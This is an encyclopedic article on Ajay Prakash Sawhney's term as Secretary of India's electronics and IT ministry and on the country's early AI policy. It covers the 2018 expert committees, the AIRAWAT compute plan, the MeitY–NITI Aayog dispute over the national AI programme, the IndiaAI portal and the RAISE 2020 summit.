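# Ajay Prakash Sawhney, India's national AI programme and the IndiaAI portal

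## Sawhney, his ministry and the four AI committees of 2018

Ajay Prakash Sawhney is a retired Indian civil servant who was Secretary of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) from June 2017 to February 2022. In those years the Indian government first tried to develop a policy for artificial intelligence. MeitY convened four expert committees in 2018 and proposed a national AI programme in 2019. In 2020 it worked with NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software and IT services companies, to open a public website about AI. A much larger scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, followed in 2024, after Sawhney retired.

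Sawhney trained as an engineer and entered government in 1984, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Mr. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*. He belonged to the Indian Administrative Service, whose officers fill most of the senior posts in the central and state governments. Tripathi's *17 IAS officers appointed as Secretaries in the Govt of India* lists him under Andhra Pradesh. He worked on putting government services online well before AI came up. DSCI's *Mr. Ajay Prakash Sawhney* lists him as a former President and CEO of the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), the MeitY body that would later run the AI website, and Semicon India's *Ajay Sawhney* dates his e-governance work to 2010–2012. He was Additional Secretary in the petroleum ministry when a Cabinet committee chose him for MeitY, as Business Standard's *Cabinet committee appoints 12 new secretaries* reported on 21 June 2017. When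 he retired, the telecom secretary, K Rajaraman, took temporary charge of MeitY, according to Electronics B2B's *MeitY gives additional responsibility to K Rajaraman*.

The Internet Governance Forum's long account of his years as Secretary covers digital payments, the government's two pandemic apps, electronics manufacturing, and national strategies for blockchain and additive manufacturing (3D printing), but it does not cover AI.

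A Secretary is the highest civil servant in an Indian ministry. He runs it from day to day and advises the minister, but he serves under the minister, and a scheme that needs large new sums also has to go to the finance ministry and the Cabinet. The minister's authority extends to small matters. MeitY's 2026 order making the Secretary chair of a new expert committee on AI, for example, was issued "with the approval of the Hon'ble Minister". For most of Sawhney's term the minister was Ravi Shankar Prasad. A decision that MeitY took between 2017 and 2022 can therefore be credited to Sawhney himself only where some record ties him to it.

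Three of the government's AI plans have similar names. The national AI programme was a funded scheme that MeitY and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, each tried to design from 2018. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists a budget of Rs 400 crore, or about $54 million, for MeitY's 2019 version (a crore is ten million). The National AI Portal, also known as INDIAai, is an information website that NeGD runs with NASSCOM. It opened on 30 May 2020. The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year, Rs 10,371.92 crore programme that the Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a funded scheme with seven pillars, covering computing power, datasets and safety tools. Sawhney was Secretary while MeitY sought the programme and opened the portal, but he had been out of office for two years when the Cabinet approved the Mission.

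### Why MeitY formed the committees

The commerce ministry took up AI before MeitY. It appointed a task force on 24 August 2017, which reported on 19 January 2018 and asked for an inter-ministerial "National Artificial Intelligence Mission", according to a government statement in SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission*. Despite its name, this was to be a coordinating agency, distinct from the Mission of 2024. Reddy (2018) reported in *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision* that the task force also wanted six research centres, along with data banks and exchanges under an ombudsman.

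The 2018 budget tasked NITI Aayog with setting up a national programme on AI. On 8 February 2018 the Committee of Secretaries, where the ministries' top civil servants meet, told NITI Aayog to write a national strategy in consultation with the ministries concerned. The next day a senior official announced that the IT ministry had formed four AI committees of its own, according to Business Standard's *IT Min forms 4 groups to deliberate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

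Those two days alone are not enough to show rivalry, and a ministry does not usually assemble four committees overnight. The government's explanation, given in Digital India's *Artificial Intelligence Committees Reports*, is that AI might have a large effect on the economy and society and that MeitY wanted a policy framework for it. Still, MeitY's four committees added to the many government groups working on AI, and the risk of duplicated work was real. Reddy, who sat on a separate AI task force at the defence ministry, warned in March 2018 that the commerce ministry's focus areas looked much like NITI Aayog's.

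All four committees had common terms of reference. Koshy appears to reproduce them in *India's Comprehensive Plan for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development and Governance*, though on a page that conflates the 2018 committees with a 2025 consultation. In that version, the committees were to identify areas where India could adopt AI faster and places in government where it could lower costs or improve services. They were also to propose a technical platform, including sources of data, and a framework for research, with centres of excellence; recommend policy on law, privacy and cyber security; and suggest ways to address concerns about jobs and retraining.

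The ministry split this work by subject:

- Committee A took platforms and data, and proposed a shared hub for data, tools and literature, the National AI Resource Platform (NAIRP).
- Committee B took "national missions", meaning large projects to apply AI in key sectors.
- Committee C took technological capabilities, policy, skills and research.
- Committee D took cyber security, safety, law and ethics.

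R Chandrashekhar, a former Secretary of MeitY and president of NASSCOM until March 2018, chaired Committee C. The public notices are less specific about the other three chairs. Digital Watch's *Indian government creates committees on AI* says only that government officials and industry experts would lead the committees. The ministry's text on releasing the four reports, which SCC Online reprinted, gives their titles but does not name the chairs.

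That text also does not list the missions that Committee B chose. Early news reports described one committee's subject as "citizen-centric" services, which probably became Committee B's brief. Committee C's members repeatedly relied on Committee B's choices without naming them. They expected Committee B to pick the sectors and then, within each, a few problems that AI could solve cheaply and at scale. They said this task was harder than it might appear. Their own examples were health, education, e-governance, transport, agriculture and digital inclusion, but these do not show what Committee B chose.

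Sawhney was Secretary when the ministry formed the committees, but the published record of their origin shows no further involvement by him. He is not listed among Committee C's members. MeitY's representative on that committee was B K Murthy, a senior ministry official, who served as convenor.

### Committee C's plan

Committee C published its conclusions as *Report of Committee* (2019). The cover is dated July 2019, seventeen months after the committee was formed, but the committee most likely wrote the bulk of the report in the spring of 2018. The report says NITI Aayog and MeitY were still working on the national strategy, although NITI Aayog put its discussion paper online on 4 June 2018. It also describes India's data protection framework as still in preparation, and the newest item in its bibliography dates from March 2018. This timing would mean that the committee developed its proposals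 in parallel with NITI Aayog's strategy rather than in response to it.

The committee's members included professors from three technical institutes, the director of a state computing centre and a representative of the chip company NVIDIA. Its invited members included a director of Intel and two people from NASSCOM, one of them Debjani Ghosh, who had followed Chandrashekhar as NASSCOM's president. No member came from a consumer, labour or civil liberties group.

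The committee wanted a governing structure with three parts. A National Council on AI would sit at the top, with members from government, universities and industry and a few independent experts. NITI Aayog would set up the council and pass its advice to the other ministries, because AI concerned all of them. Similar councils would steer the missions in each sector.

The council's eminent members would meet only occasionally, so it would have a permanent secretariat to run its work. The committee wanted the secretariat to keep the national strategy up to date, act as a think tank on questions such as which research the government should fund, and coordinate the work of ministries and research centres. It would sit inside MeitY because the committee considered the work heavily technical.

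Centres of excellence formed the third part. The central and state governments would at least partly fund them. Universities would lead the centres that leaned towards research, and companies would lead those that leaned towards putting systems to use. The committee insisted that the secretariat coordinate the centres loosely, because AI was new and people working on it needed the freedom to experiment and fail.

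MeitY would probably have had more influence than NITI Aayog in practice, although this arrangement formally divided the roles evenly between them. A council that meets periodically depends on whoever drafts its papers between meetings, and here the drafters would also have served as the think tank and the coordinators. The committee did not discuss what should happen if the two bodies disagreed.

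Its proposed budget included Rs 5,000 crore over five years to retrain about two million people, at an average of Rs 25,000 each, and another Rs 2,000 crore to invest in venture funds that back AI startups. It also included Rs 10 crore for a national AI portal, which was sketched in an annexure. In 2019, MeitY proposed Rs 400 crore for its entire national programme, equal to 8% of the retraining budget.

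The committee's central choice was to put the use of AI ahead of basic research, for several reasons. AI systems improve with use, so a country that waits for better technology also gives up the data and experience that would improve it. Foreign companies and governments were already spending more on research than India could match. The committee also thought that the technology was no longer scarce, but the ability to apply it on a large scale was. It estimated that only about 5% of a typical AI application is AI and the rest is ordinary information processing and management. It also expected doctors, farmers and officials to believe in AI only once they had seen it work.

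*Report of Committee* therefore stressed proofs of concept, small trials with real users. Three to five states would compete to host them in each sector, and each trial would have to produce tangible results within six to twelve months. The government would pay its own institutions' costs and support one or two startups per trial, while large companies would cover their own costs. Because nobody was bidding for a contract at this stage, a trial's aims could change as it went along. Competitive bidding would come later, if the government paid to expand a successful trial.

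This is a sensible argument about priorities, but it is hard to reconcile with other things the committee wrote. The members insist that India "cannot afford to be mere adopter of technology" and ask for public money to develop AI processors. Their compromise is to fund basic research according to need, but they do not say who would judge that need.

### Rules for AI, and Committee D

The same preference for use shaped Committee C's view of regulation. The committee distinguished between rules that control AI, rules that enable it, and the removal of old rules that hinder it. It argued that India should concentrate on the last two and, for now, pass no rules to control how people use AI. Hardly anyone in the country was yet using the technology at scale, and premature rules could stifle the industry. The committee preferred to learn from the trials which rules were needed.

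It cited two obstacles: researchers needed full official permission even to test a drone they were developing, and a security company that probed a website for weaknesses broke the law even if the owner had agreed and no harm followed.

The committee made an exception for data, where it accepted control and wanted privacy laws based on the OECD's principles of fair information practice. It proposed that patients be able to make one hospital share their records with another, with punishment for hospitals that refused. But it opposed most requirements to keep data inside India, and it asked that privacy rules leave developers enough well-labelled data to work with.

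The committee largely left ethics and law to Committee D. It put technical standards and pilot projects in the short term, ethical principles in the medium term, and social and legal questions in the long term.

Committee D's known recommendations mostly concern security. According to Chronicle India's *Committee on Cyber Security, Safety, Legal and Ethical Issues*, the committee called for more work on tools that use AI to defend against cyber attacks, and for research into the new kinds of weakness that AI applications introduce. It also proposed competitions to select teams for further support, and infrastructure for anonymising data. It is unclear what the committee recommended on liability and ethics.

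The two committees' security proposals complement each other well. None of these four proposals would restrict anyone's use of AI. Infrastructure for anonymising data would help release the datasets Committee C wanted, and changing the law on probing websites, as Committee C suggested, would make it easier to do security research of the kind Committee D had in mind.

The committees could have conflicted over liability. Committee C put legal questions off to the long term, but it also asked the government to clarify who is liable when AI takes part in a diagnosis or an operation, and to protect intermediaries from liability. A hospital needs to know who is liable before it uses such a system. Protecting intermediaries is itself a position on liability, and it favours technology companies over injured patients unless somebody else has to pay. Committee C presumed that Committee D would cover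 the legal issues fully, and trusted MeitY to resolve any inconsistencies between the reports.

MeitY still shared Committee C's general attitude in 2024, when it favoured a "light touch approach", according to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024). That March the government had briefly required companies to get permission before releasing certain AI models, but one official told Mohanty and Sahu that the idea had come from another agency. By 2026 India had rules on labelling AI-generated content and a data protection statute that was coming into force in stages, but its general AI guidelines were not binding and it had no AI regulator, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. This was close to what Committee C had advised, but it does not show that MeitY was acting on the advice, since Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry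 and civil society that India did not yet need a comprehensive AI law.

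## Plans for shared compute and data, and the dispute over who would run the programme

In *Report of Committee*, Committee C listed what a country needs for AI under "three tenets": data, compute and algorithms. AI systems learn from data, so the committee wanted India to digitise its records and put sensors into areas such as medical care and transport. It warned that most fields in India did not yet have enough clean data, and that many older records were not digital. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. The committee wanted industry, research centres and universities to have machines suited to this work, and networks that could carry sensor readings quickly and securely. Algorithms are the procedures by which a system learns from data. For these, India mainly lacked skilled people, so the committee proposed training and research.

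MeitY's Committee A and NITI Aayog each proposed a shared platform for part of this list. Committee A's National AI Resource Platform (NAIRP) would mostly have helped with data, and NITI Aayog's AIRAWAT with compute.

### The two platforms

Committee A described NAIRP as an open central hub for knowledge about AI and machine learning, according to Chronicle India's *Committee on Platforms and Data for AI*. Its main technical feature was a common standard for metadata, the information that describes a resource, such as what a dataset contains, who owns it and how it was collected. Universities, companies and government departments describe their resources in different ways, which makes the resources hard to find and even harder to combine. With one standard, a single search could cover data, tools and literature from many owners.

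AIRAWAT, short for "AI Research, Analytics and knoWledge Assimilation platform", was to be a publicly funded cloud computing service for AI. NITI Aayog recommended it in 2018 and published a design in January 2020, which IndBiz's *NITI Aayog plans cloud platform for next-gen tech* (2020) announced on 21 January. The design, NITI Aayog's *AIRAWAT* (2020), begins by explaining why India's existing supercomputers were unsuitable. Their owners had bought them for particular jobs such as weather modelling, they were running at full capacity, and only a few leading institutes and government bodies could use them. They were also suited to conventional simulations, which mostly write out results, whereas AI training reads the same data repeatedly. The government's own cloud, MeghRaj, ran on ordinary processors and could not take graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training.

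NITI Aayog chose to put the new machines in one large facility, which researchers, startups and government bodies across the country could reach over the National Knowledge Network, the government's high-speed research network. It had considered spreading them over several sites, but thought this would suit only small projects and repeat the same costs at each site. It had also considered renting from commercial clouds, but objected to their unpredictable bandwidth charges and the risks of sharing data with them. An academic institution would host the facility, a contractor would build and maintain it, and a task force drawn from several ministries would oversee both. NITI Aayog expected the work to take six months from financial approval, and left the price to open bidding.

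The facility was to have a capacity of more than 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). NITI Aayog wrote that this would exceed India's top 20 supercomputers combined and put the country level with Europe and Japan. Both comparisons are doubtful because they mix two units. The 100 petaflops are "AI flops", which measure how fast a machine runs neural networks, usually with low-precision arithmetic. Standard supercomputer rankings count high-precision calculations, which are much slower. Japan's ABCI, one of NITI Aayog's two models for AIRAWAT, was rated at 550 petaflops for AI but only 37 at high precision. In the same proportion, 100 AI petaflops would be about 7 at high precision, less than the combined peak of about 10 that India's five largest supercomputers already had. AIRAWAT would also have had less than a fifth of ABCI's AI capacity. It would still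 have been a large improvement for Indian AI researchers, since the most ambitious other AI machine then planned in the country, at a laboratory in Delhi, was to have 5 petaflops.

Suppose a university team wants to build a model that recognises rice diseases from phone photographs. (NITI Aayog listed crop infestations among AIRAWAT's possible uses.) The team has a few thousand photographs from its own district, too few for a model that has to work elsewhere. It could search NAIRP for more, and might find one collection at an agricultural university and another in a state department. The metadata would show the crops and diseases each collection covered, the place and date of the photographs, and the terms of use. The same search could turn up image-labelling software and papers on earlier models.

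The team would then apply to AIRAWAT to train its model, which means passing all the photographs through the model many times and adjusting it after each batch. The host institution could approve a small project itself, while a very large one would go to the task force. The team would log in from its campus, store the photographs next to the processors and use ready-made machine learning software.

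A team would need both platforms, NAIRP for the photographs and AIRAWAT for a machine adequate to train a model on them. Neither would collect new photographs or test the finished model in farmers' fields. Committee C's small trials with real users were meant for the field testing.

The platforms therefore complemented each other, but the plans around them overlapped. NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2018, also proposed a National AI Marketplace, where people could trade data, labelling work and finished models. Its purpose was close to NAIRP's, although an open hub need not set prices. The strategy also included Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) for basic research and International Centres of Transformational AI (ICTAIs) to develop applications with companies. MeitY's Committee C had proposed centres of excellence with almost the same division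 of work. If NITI Aayog and MeitY had both carried out their plans in full, the rice team would have had two national catalogues to search and two sets of centres to approach.

### The rival proposals

The 2018 budget had given the national programme to NITI Aayog. In the introduction to NITI Aayog's strategy, its chief executive, Amitabh Kant, wrote that the document had "consciously avoided" specifics such as execution and cost because these needed wider consultation. The strategy therefore left open who would run the programme and how much money they would have.

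In January 2019 MeitY announced its own plan for a national AI centre, which would open by July, according to Kumar in *NITI Aayog's Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Receives Clearance from The Finance Ministry*. The finance minister, Piyush Goyal, backed the centre in the interim budget in February, although the previous budget had given the programme to NITI Aayog. The centre would be a hub for centres of excellence, and nine priority areas had already been chosen. By October 2019 the government had still not explained what had become of the centre.

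NITI Aayog's request for money became public in May 2019. FII News' *Planned* (2019) dates the first report to 19 May and gives the sum as Rs 7,500 crore over three years. Finance Intellect's *Niti Aayog provides a Rs 7,500-crore proposal for AI platform, research institutes* shows that the money was for AIRAWAT, five COREs and 20 ICTAIs, although Analytics India Magazine's headline, *NITI Aayog Urgest Govt To Invest ₹7,500 Crore In New Cloud Platform*, presents it all as funding for AIRAWAT. A member of NITI Aayog would head the task force in charge.

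The request went first to the finance ministry's Expenditure Finance Committee, which examines large spending proposals. By August 2019 the committee had cleared Rs 7,000 crore, to last until 2024–25, according to Electronics For You. The total was only 7% less than NITI Aayog had requested, but the yearly amount fell much further, from Rs 2,500 crore to about Rs 1,400 crore if spending began in 2020–21. Analytics India Magazine's *NITI Aayog To Get ₹7,000 Crore To Execute AI Project* reports that an official told the press NITI Aayog would probably act as the ministry in charge and was already circulating a note for the Cabinet.

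MeitY had sent the same finance committee a separate proposal for a national AI programme. Most accounts put it at Rs 400 crore, though Electronics For You gives Rs 470–480 crore, perhaps from a different draft. Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY's Conflict Over AI Mission* prints the two bodies' sums as "INR 7 Cr" and "INR 4 Cr", which are misprints, since seven crore rupees was about $1 million. Hunt (2019), in *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*, gives Rs 70 billion (Rs 7,000 crore) and Rs 4 billion (Rs 400 crore).

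NITI Aayog's plan was more than 17 times as expensive as MeitY's, and the finance committee asked both bodies to explain the difference. Much of the difference arose because the plans covered different work, so MeitY's lower budget was not evidence that it could do NITI Aayog's work for less. MeitY proposed a web portal, AI applications, and proofs of concept in health and education, while NITI Aayog proposed 25 research centres and a national computing facility.

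In August 2019, MeitY officials complained at a meeting between ministries that NITI Aayog's plan overlapped with their own work in many areas. Electronics B2B describes the complaint as verbal and says MeitY had opposed NITI Aayog's role in AI several times before. A senior NITI Aayog official replied that no single ministry could have a monopoly on AI and that every department should adopt it without duplicating work. According to Inc42, MeitY also asked the finance ministry to step in.

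The press accounts do not list the overlaps MeitY had in mind. It likely meant the marketplace and the research centres, and if so, the complaint had some merit. The complaint was weaker on compute, because MeitY's proposal included nothing like AIRAWAT.

Money probably mattered in the dispute as well. MeitY had asked for Rs 12,059.39 crore for 2019–20 and received Rs 6,654 crore, according to the Standing Committee on Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2019-20)* (2019). MeitY told this parliamentary committee that the finance ministry usually raised budgets by only 5–7% a year, but by more when the government approved new schemes or policies. A new AI programme was therefore one of the few ways for MeitY's budget to grow faster. NITI Aayog's plan, at Rs 1,400 crore a year, would have added about a fifth to it.

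### The VijayRaghavan committee

The government responded in October 2019 with a four-member committee, which GKToday's *K Vijay Raghavan committee to resolve MeitY and NITI fight* (2019) reported on 23 October. K. VijayRaghavan, the government's principal scientific adviser, chaired it. The other members were NITI Aayog's chief executive and the Secretaries of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology. Their task was to find duplicated work and specify what each agency would do.

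Hunt reported that a senior NITI Aayog official denied any tension with MeitY, saying, "We work together to take India forward." Another unnamed official said in the same report that the government had formed the committee to resolve overlaps between the two bodies' plans. MeitY's complaint in August makes the denial hard to accept as it stands, although officials can cooperate on daily work while their organisations compete for a budget.

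Both sides of the dispute were represented, so VijayRaghavan and the science department were in a position to decide it. But the science department had its own interest, because it ran a research mission on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software and sensors) whose AI part was to follow NITI Aayog's strategy.

Sawhney was on the committee because he was Secretary of MeitY. This is his clearest link to the dispute, but accounts of the committee do not record what he argued there and attribute the August complaint to unnamed MeitY officials.

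Sawhney had another opportunity to press for AI money on 25 October 2019, when MeitY officials gave evidence to the parliamentary committee and its members asked how the reduced budget would affect the ministry's schemes. The committee's report attributes the answer to "the Secretary, MeitY", the post he held. He talked about electronics manufacturing, saying that companies were looking for alternatives to China and that India was competing for them with countries such as Vietnam and Thailand, but that a smaller budget reduced what it could offer. He gave the example of a scheme for manufacturing clusters that MeitY had been unable to start in its new form.

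This fits what is known of his priorities as Secretary, but one answer to a general question is weak evidence of how much he cared about AI. The ministry's budget table had no separate line for an AI programme, and the finance ministry had not yet funded one. Any smaller AI projects could have come under research, which received Rs 416 crore of the Rs 769.70 crore MeitY had requested.

The dispute took months to settle. On 11 December 2019 the planning minister told Parliament that the government was still finalising how to implement the strategy, according to the Ministry of Planning's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). NITI Aayog published its AIRAWAT design the next month and called for a task force "immediately", although the VijayRaghavan committee's decision was not yet public. It also suggested paying for AIRAWAT by adding to the funds of the National Supercomputing Mission. MeitY and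 the science department financed that mission's work at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a research body under MeitY. They gave it Rs 586 crore in 2019–20, according to the Standing Committee on Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2020-21)* (2020). AIRAWAT, NITI Aayog's main infrastructure project, might therefore have depended on MeitY's cooperation whoever won the dispute.

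MeitY was in charge by 17 September 2020. Rajya Sabha's *National strategy on artificial intelligence* (2020) records that the planning minister told the upper house that day that MeitY was steering the draft Cabinet note on the strategy and that the government was examining it. The press later reported that MeitY would implement the programme and NITI Aayog would help with planning and support. Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning* says that the decision followed the VijayRaghavan committee's work. In the same article, a NITI Aayog official explained that the think tank does not run programmes, with a few exceptions. It did not generally run them in 2019 either, but officials at that time expected it to run this one.

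MeitY won control of the programme but largely gave up its own, smaller version. An official said the ministry was drafting a new proposal with a budget "close" to NITI Aayog's Rs 7,000 crore. The new programme would absorb the government's existing centres of excellence in AI and related fields. The technical institutes would do research, and companies would apply the results. The proposed budget was ambitious for a ministry whose entire budget for 2020–21 was Rs 6,899.03 crore. The finance ministry had cut MeitY's previous budget by Rs 814.54 crore partway through the year.

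The go-ahead for MeitY settled only who would run the programme. The Cabinet still had to approve the money, and there is no known Cabinet approval of either NITI Aayog's plan or MeitY's revised one. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the government's AI policy since 2018, mentions no Cabinet approval before that of the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Some headlines made the outcome sound more final than it was. Inc42's *India’s AI Mission Gets Go-Ahead* said the mission would "now be a reality", and Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY gets go-ahead to implement National AI Mission* was still reporting the go-ahead as news in January 2021.

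## The National AI Portal, the RAISE 2020 summit and Sawhney's public statements on AI

While the national AI programme was awaiting funding, MeitY completed two smaller projects, the National AI Portal and the RAISE 2020 summit. Most of Sawhney's known remarks about AI come from events connected with them.

### The portal

Annexure 3 of *Report of Committee* contains Committee C's design for the website. The committee wanted a single site for "everything AI in India", where companies, researchers, startups and officials could meet and show their work. The planned pages included case studies, datasets, research papers, startup profiles, careers advice, discussion groups and live question sessions with experts.

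The committee divided the work into five phases. The partners would research the industry and plan the site, then build, test and open it. After a publicity campaign, they would keep adding material, some of it from the public, and finally measure traffic and engagement. MeitY would own the portal, and the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's IT agency, would supply the technology. NASSCOM would coordinate the partners. Companies would contribute experts and host events, and universities would contribute research.

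The finance minister, Piyush Goyal, promised the portal in the interim budget of 1 February 2019, as NDTV's *National Artificial Intelligence Portal To Help Boost Sector* reported. That was five months before the date on the committee's report, but the committee had probably written most of the text by then, so the idea may still have come from the committee's design. Goyal said the portal would launch soon, but it launched almost sixteen months later.

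IT minister Ravi Shankar Prasad opened the portal on 30 May 2020, with contents close to the design. Pandey, in *Shri Ravi Shankar Prasad, Honorable Union Minister launches National AI Portal*, lists articles, case studies and research reports; directories of startups, investment funds and colleges; and sections on learning and new job roles. Hunt (2020) writes in *India launches one-stop AI portal* that MeitY, NITI Aayog and the state governments would also share ideas there.

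The division of labour changed more. Hunt names MeitY and NASSCOM as the developers. Pandey, writing for NIC, credits MeitY and "the IT Industry" and mentions no technical work by NIC, although NIC is part of MeitY and may have done some under the ministry's name. NASSCOM also operated the portal jointly with NeGD, a larger role than the coordinating one it had in the design. Neither account mentions Sawhney.

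On the same day the government launched "Responsible AI for Youth", a school programme MeitY had created with Intel India. Each state would nominate ten teachers, and each teacher would pick 25 to 50 students. The students would train online and build AI projects with a social purpose, and independent experts would choose the best 20.

The portal opened at ai.gov.in. By 24 September 2020 the government was using indiaai.gov.in for its summit website, and by May 2021 the portal had moved there. The exact date of the move is unclear. The IndiaAI Mission later took the same name.

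At the portal's first anniversary event, on 28 May 2021, its operators published a count of its contents. India Education Diary's *National AI Portal (INDIAai) celebrates its first anniversary today* (2021) lists more than 550 articles, 34 podcasts, 10 webinars, 76 case studies and 48 research reports. The portal also listed over 250 startups, 23 investment funds, 30 colleges and 105 government initiatives, 30 of them by states. It had published a steady stream of more than ten articles a week, but the figures do not show how many people read them. NeGD comes closest to a usage figure in an undated description of the portal, which states that users wrote 15% of the submissions it received. Without the total number of submissions, this could mean a handful of articles or several hundred. Committee C had wanted the operators to track traffic, but if they did, the anniversary figures did not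 include the results.

The portal supplied information about AI but no computing power, and it was neither a large store of data nor a search hub like NAIRP. The design had included a page for datasets, but no datasets appear in the launch reports or the anniversary count. The team working on rice diseases could have used the portal to find a startup working on crops or read about a similar project, but could not have got photographs or processors from it.

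### RAISE 2020

RAISE 2020, short for "Responsible AI for Social Empowerment", was the Indian government's first AI summit. MeitY prepared for it with an industry consultation in Delhi on 26 February 2020. Sawhney chaired the meeting, joined by five other officials. According to NeGD (2020), the participants included four business associations, among them NASSCOM, and companies such as Intel, Oracle and Reliance Industries. No consumer, labour or civil liberties group appears in the published lists. The government also opened a competition for AI startups at the meeting.

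The summit was planned for April in New Delhi. NeGD gives the dates as 10–12 April, while India Education Diary's *Government of India announces Maiden Summit on Artificial Intelligence* gives 11–12 April. The second account also describes a startup contest before the two-day summit, which probably explains the extra day. India went into lockdown in late March because of the pandemic, and the summit was held online from 5 to 9 October.

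NITI Aayog had become a joint organiser by then, although it had not been among the bodies that announced the summit in February. The two former rivals for the AI programme were running the summit together.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the summit. It had 45 sessions and around 300 speakers, according to eGov Magazine's *RAISE 2020*. Registrations rose from 38,700 two days before the opening to more than 61,000 soon after it. On the last day the organisers announced that more than 79,000 people from 147 countries had "participated", as India Education Diary's *India startups leading movement on AI innovations to create solutions* reported. This figure appears to be the running total of registrations. Many people who register for a free online event never attend, so the audience was probably smaller.

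Much of the programme covered health, farming, education, transport and finance, and startups presented their products on the second day. Speakers on the final day discussed the pandemic, shared data repositories and cooperation between governments. A scientist from the national medical research council said the council was using AI to scale up COVID-19 testing. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, argued that innovation in AI depends on strong rules for consent, and said India's consent mechanisms were on par with those of developed economies. His comparison is hard to accept as a statement about the law, because India did not yet have a general data protection statute.

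The organisers hoped the national programme would follow quickly. Amitabh Kant of NITI Aayog said on 3 October that the Expenditure Finance Committee had approved the proposal and that he expected Cabinet approval "within a month or so", according to Telangana Today's *Meity to seek Cabinet approval for policy on AI-based programmes* (2020). In the same remarks he asked for 60 days. OpenGov Asia reported that the government deferred the plan after some ministries objected.

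### What Sawhney said about AI

Sawhney spoke at at least two events in 2019 with AI on the agenda, but his reported remarks covered other subjects. In January he opened an NIC technology conference and praised the agency's nationwide projects, including its systems for hospitals and courts, according to Informatics' *NIC's first Technology Conclave held* (2019). eGov Magazine (2019) reported that in August, at a Microsoft event on AI and cloud computing, he said India should start producing software products instead of only consuming them.

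In his earliest known statement on AI, at the consultation of 26 February 2020, Sawhney said that "a data-rich environment like India" could become "the world's leading AI laboratory" and eventually transform lives around the world. In a press release of 24 September, he called AI "a catalyst across industries" that could speed up development (reproduced in Embassy of India, Cairo, *Prime Minister Narendra Modi to inaugurate the summit*, 2020).

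These two statements are weak evidence of his personal views. Officials often approve quotations that their staff have drafted. Kant also used almost the same words in the September release, where he called India the potential "AI laboratory of the world" and spoke of a "data-rich environment" that would "eventually transform lives globally". The phrase also appeared in the government's general publicity for the summit, so it was probably a shared slogan.

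Sawhney was more specific when he spoke to reporters on 3 October. He said that India has 22 regional languages, that people who know only one of them cannot communicate with speakers of the others, and that AI could address this problem. Committee C had made a similar case and warned that speech recognition which works in a laboratory does much worse with varied dialects or a caller in a public place. MeitY later acted on the problem. ET Edge's *Ajay Prakash Sawhney* (2025), a conference profile, lists Bhashini, the government's language technology platform, among the projects he guided as Secretary.

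At the summit, he gave a talk after the opening ceremony and joined a final-day discussion about a roadmap for AI in India. Analytics India Magazine's *Raise 2020* quotes him without identifying the session. He hoped the summit would be a starting point for "a data-driven society", and said that India could contribute "not just Big Data but diverse data". He added that a country needs "the ability to solve problems, along with problems to solve", and that India had both.

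His later remarks were mostly about public digital platforms, which are shared systems that the government builds and other organisations can use to offer services. On 6 November 2020, in a conversation with the president of Microsoft India at a company summit, he said he was "excited about the potential of data analytics and AI technologies" and wanted startups and small businesses to add services to the government's platforms, according to Microsoft's *Government leaders share their vision on the next frontier of tech innovation* (2020). He listed AI, blockchain, mapping technology and virtual reality among the tools they might use.

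On 28 May 2021, at the portal's anniversary event, Sawhney discussed AI with Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, and Debjani Ghosh of NASSCOM. He said the most important task was to apply AI to public services and decision making, and that in "the AI mission that is now taking shape" the applied parts would get "primary focus". This is his clearest known statement on AI policy, and it matches Committee C's decision to put use ahead of basic research. Because he said it in conversation, it is also somewhat better evidence of his views than a line in a press release. But he did not mention the committee, and he had worked on e-governance for years before it met, so he could easily have reached the same view without it.

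### The argument from data

Sawhney did not set out his claim about India's data as a formal argument, but his statements from 2020 can be put together into one:

1. India produces a great deal of data.
2. Its data are unusually diverse.
3. AI systems improve when they learn from more data and from more diverse data. (Sawhney left this unsaid.)
4. India has important problems to solve and people who can solve them.
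5. Systems that work in India will also help people in other countries. (He implied this when he spoke of transforming lives globally.)
6. India therefore has the potential to become the world's leading AI laboratory.

Committee C partly agreed about the quantity of data. It thought India was "becoming data-rich in many areas" because of smartphones, online services, cameras and Aadhaar, the national identity system. But it also warned about undigitised records and found that even digital ones often followed no common standard. A hospital may have complete electronic payment records but keep its patient files on paper, and another hospital may use different names for the same illnesses. This leaves plenty of data for detecting payment fraud but too little usable data for predicting disease. The premise was therefore weakest in fields such as health, which the summit put near the top of its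 programme.

The committee expected this to improve. It argued that once India digitised, its size would produce massive amounts of data very quickly, and the country would only have to make sure that the data were usable and properly labelled. That is a lot of work, because even if millions of farmers photograph their crops, someone who knows plant diseases has to label the pictures before a model can learn from them. Data also belong to many hospitals, companies and departments, so a country can have a great deal of data that few of its researchers can use.

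Diversity also increases the amount of data needed to build a speech system. Suppose a project has 22,000 hours of recordings. In a country with one language, all of them can train the same system. If they are divided equally among 22 languages, there are 1,000 hours for each, and dialects divide them further. A system that handles this variety may, however, be unusually robust.

The claim about ability has a similar weakness. India has a large IT workforce, but Committee C found that few institutions offered a specialised master's degree in AI. Most students studied AI only in optional courses, which were largely ineffective because good teachers and practical experience were scarce. The argument also leaves out compute, which a laboratory needs as much as data. NITI Aayog considered India's compute inadequate that same year.

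Whether Indian systems would help people elsewhere depends on the place. A translation tool that handles poor phone lines and mixed languages could be useful in much of Africa and South-East Asia. A model trained on Indian patients may be less accurate for patients in Europe. Sawhney gave no examples of systems that would or would not help people abroad.

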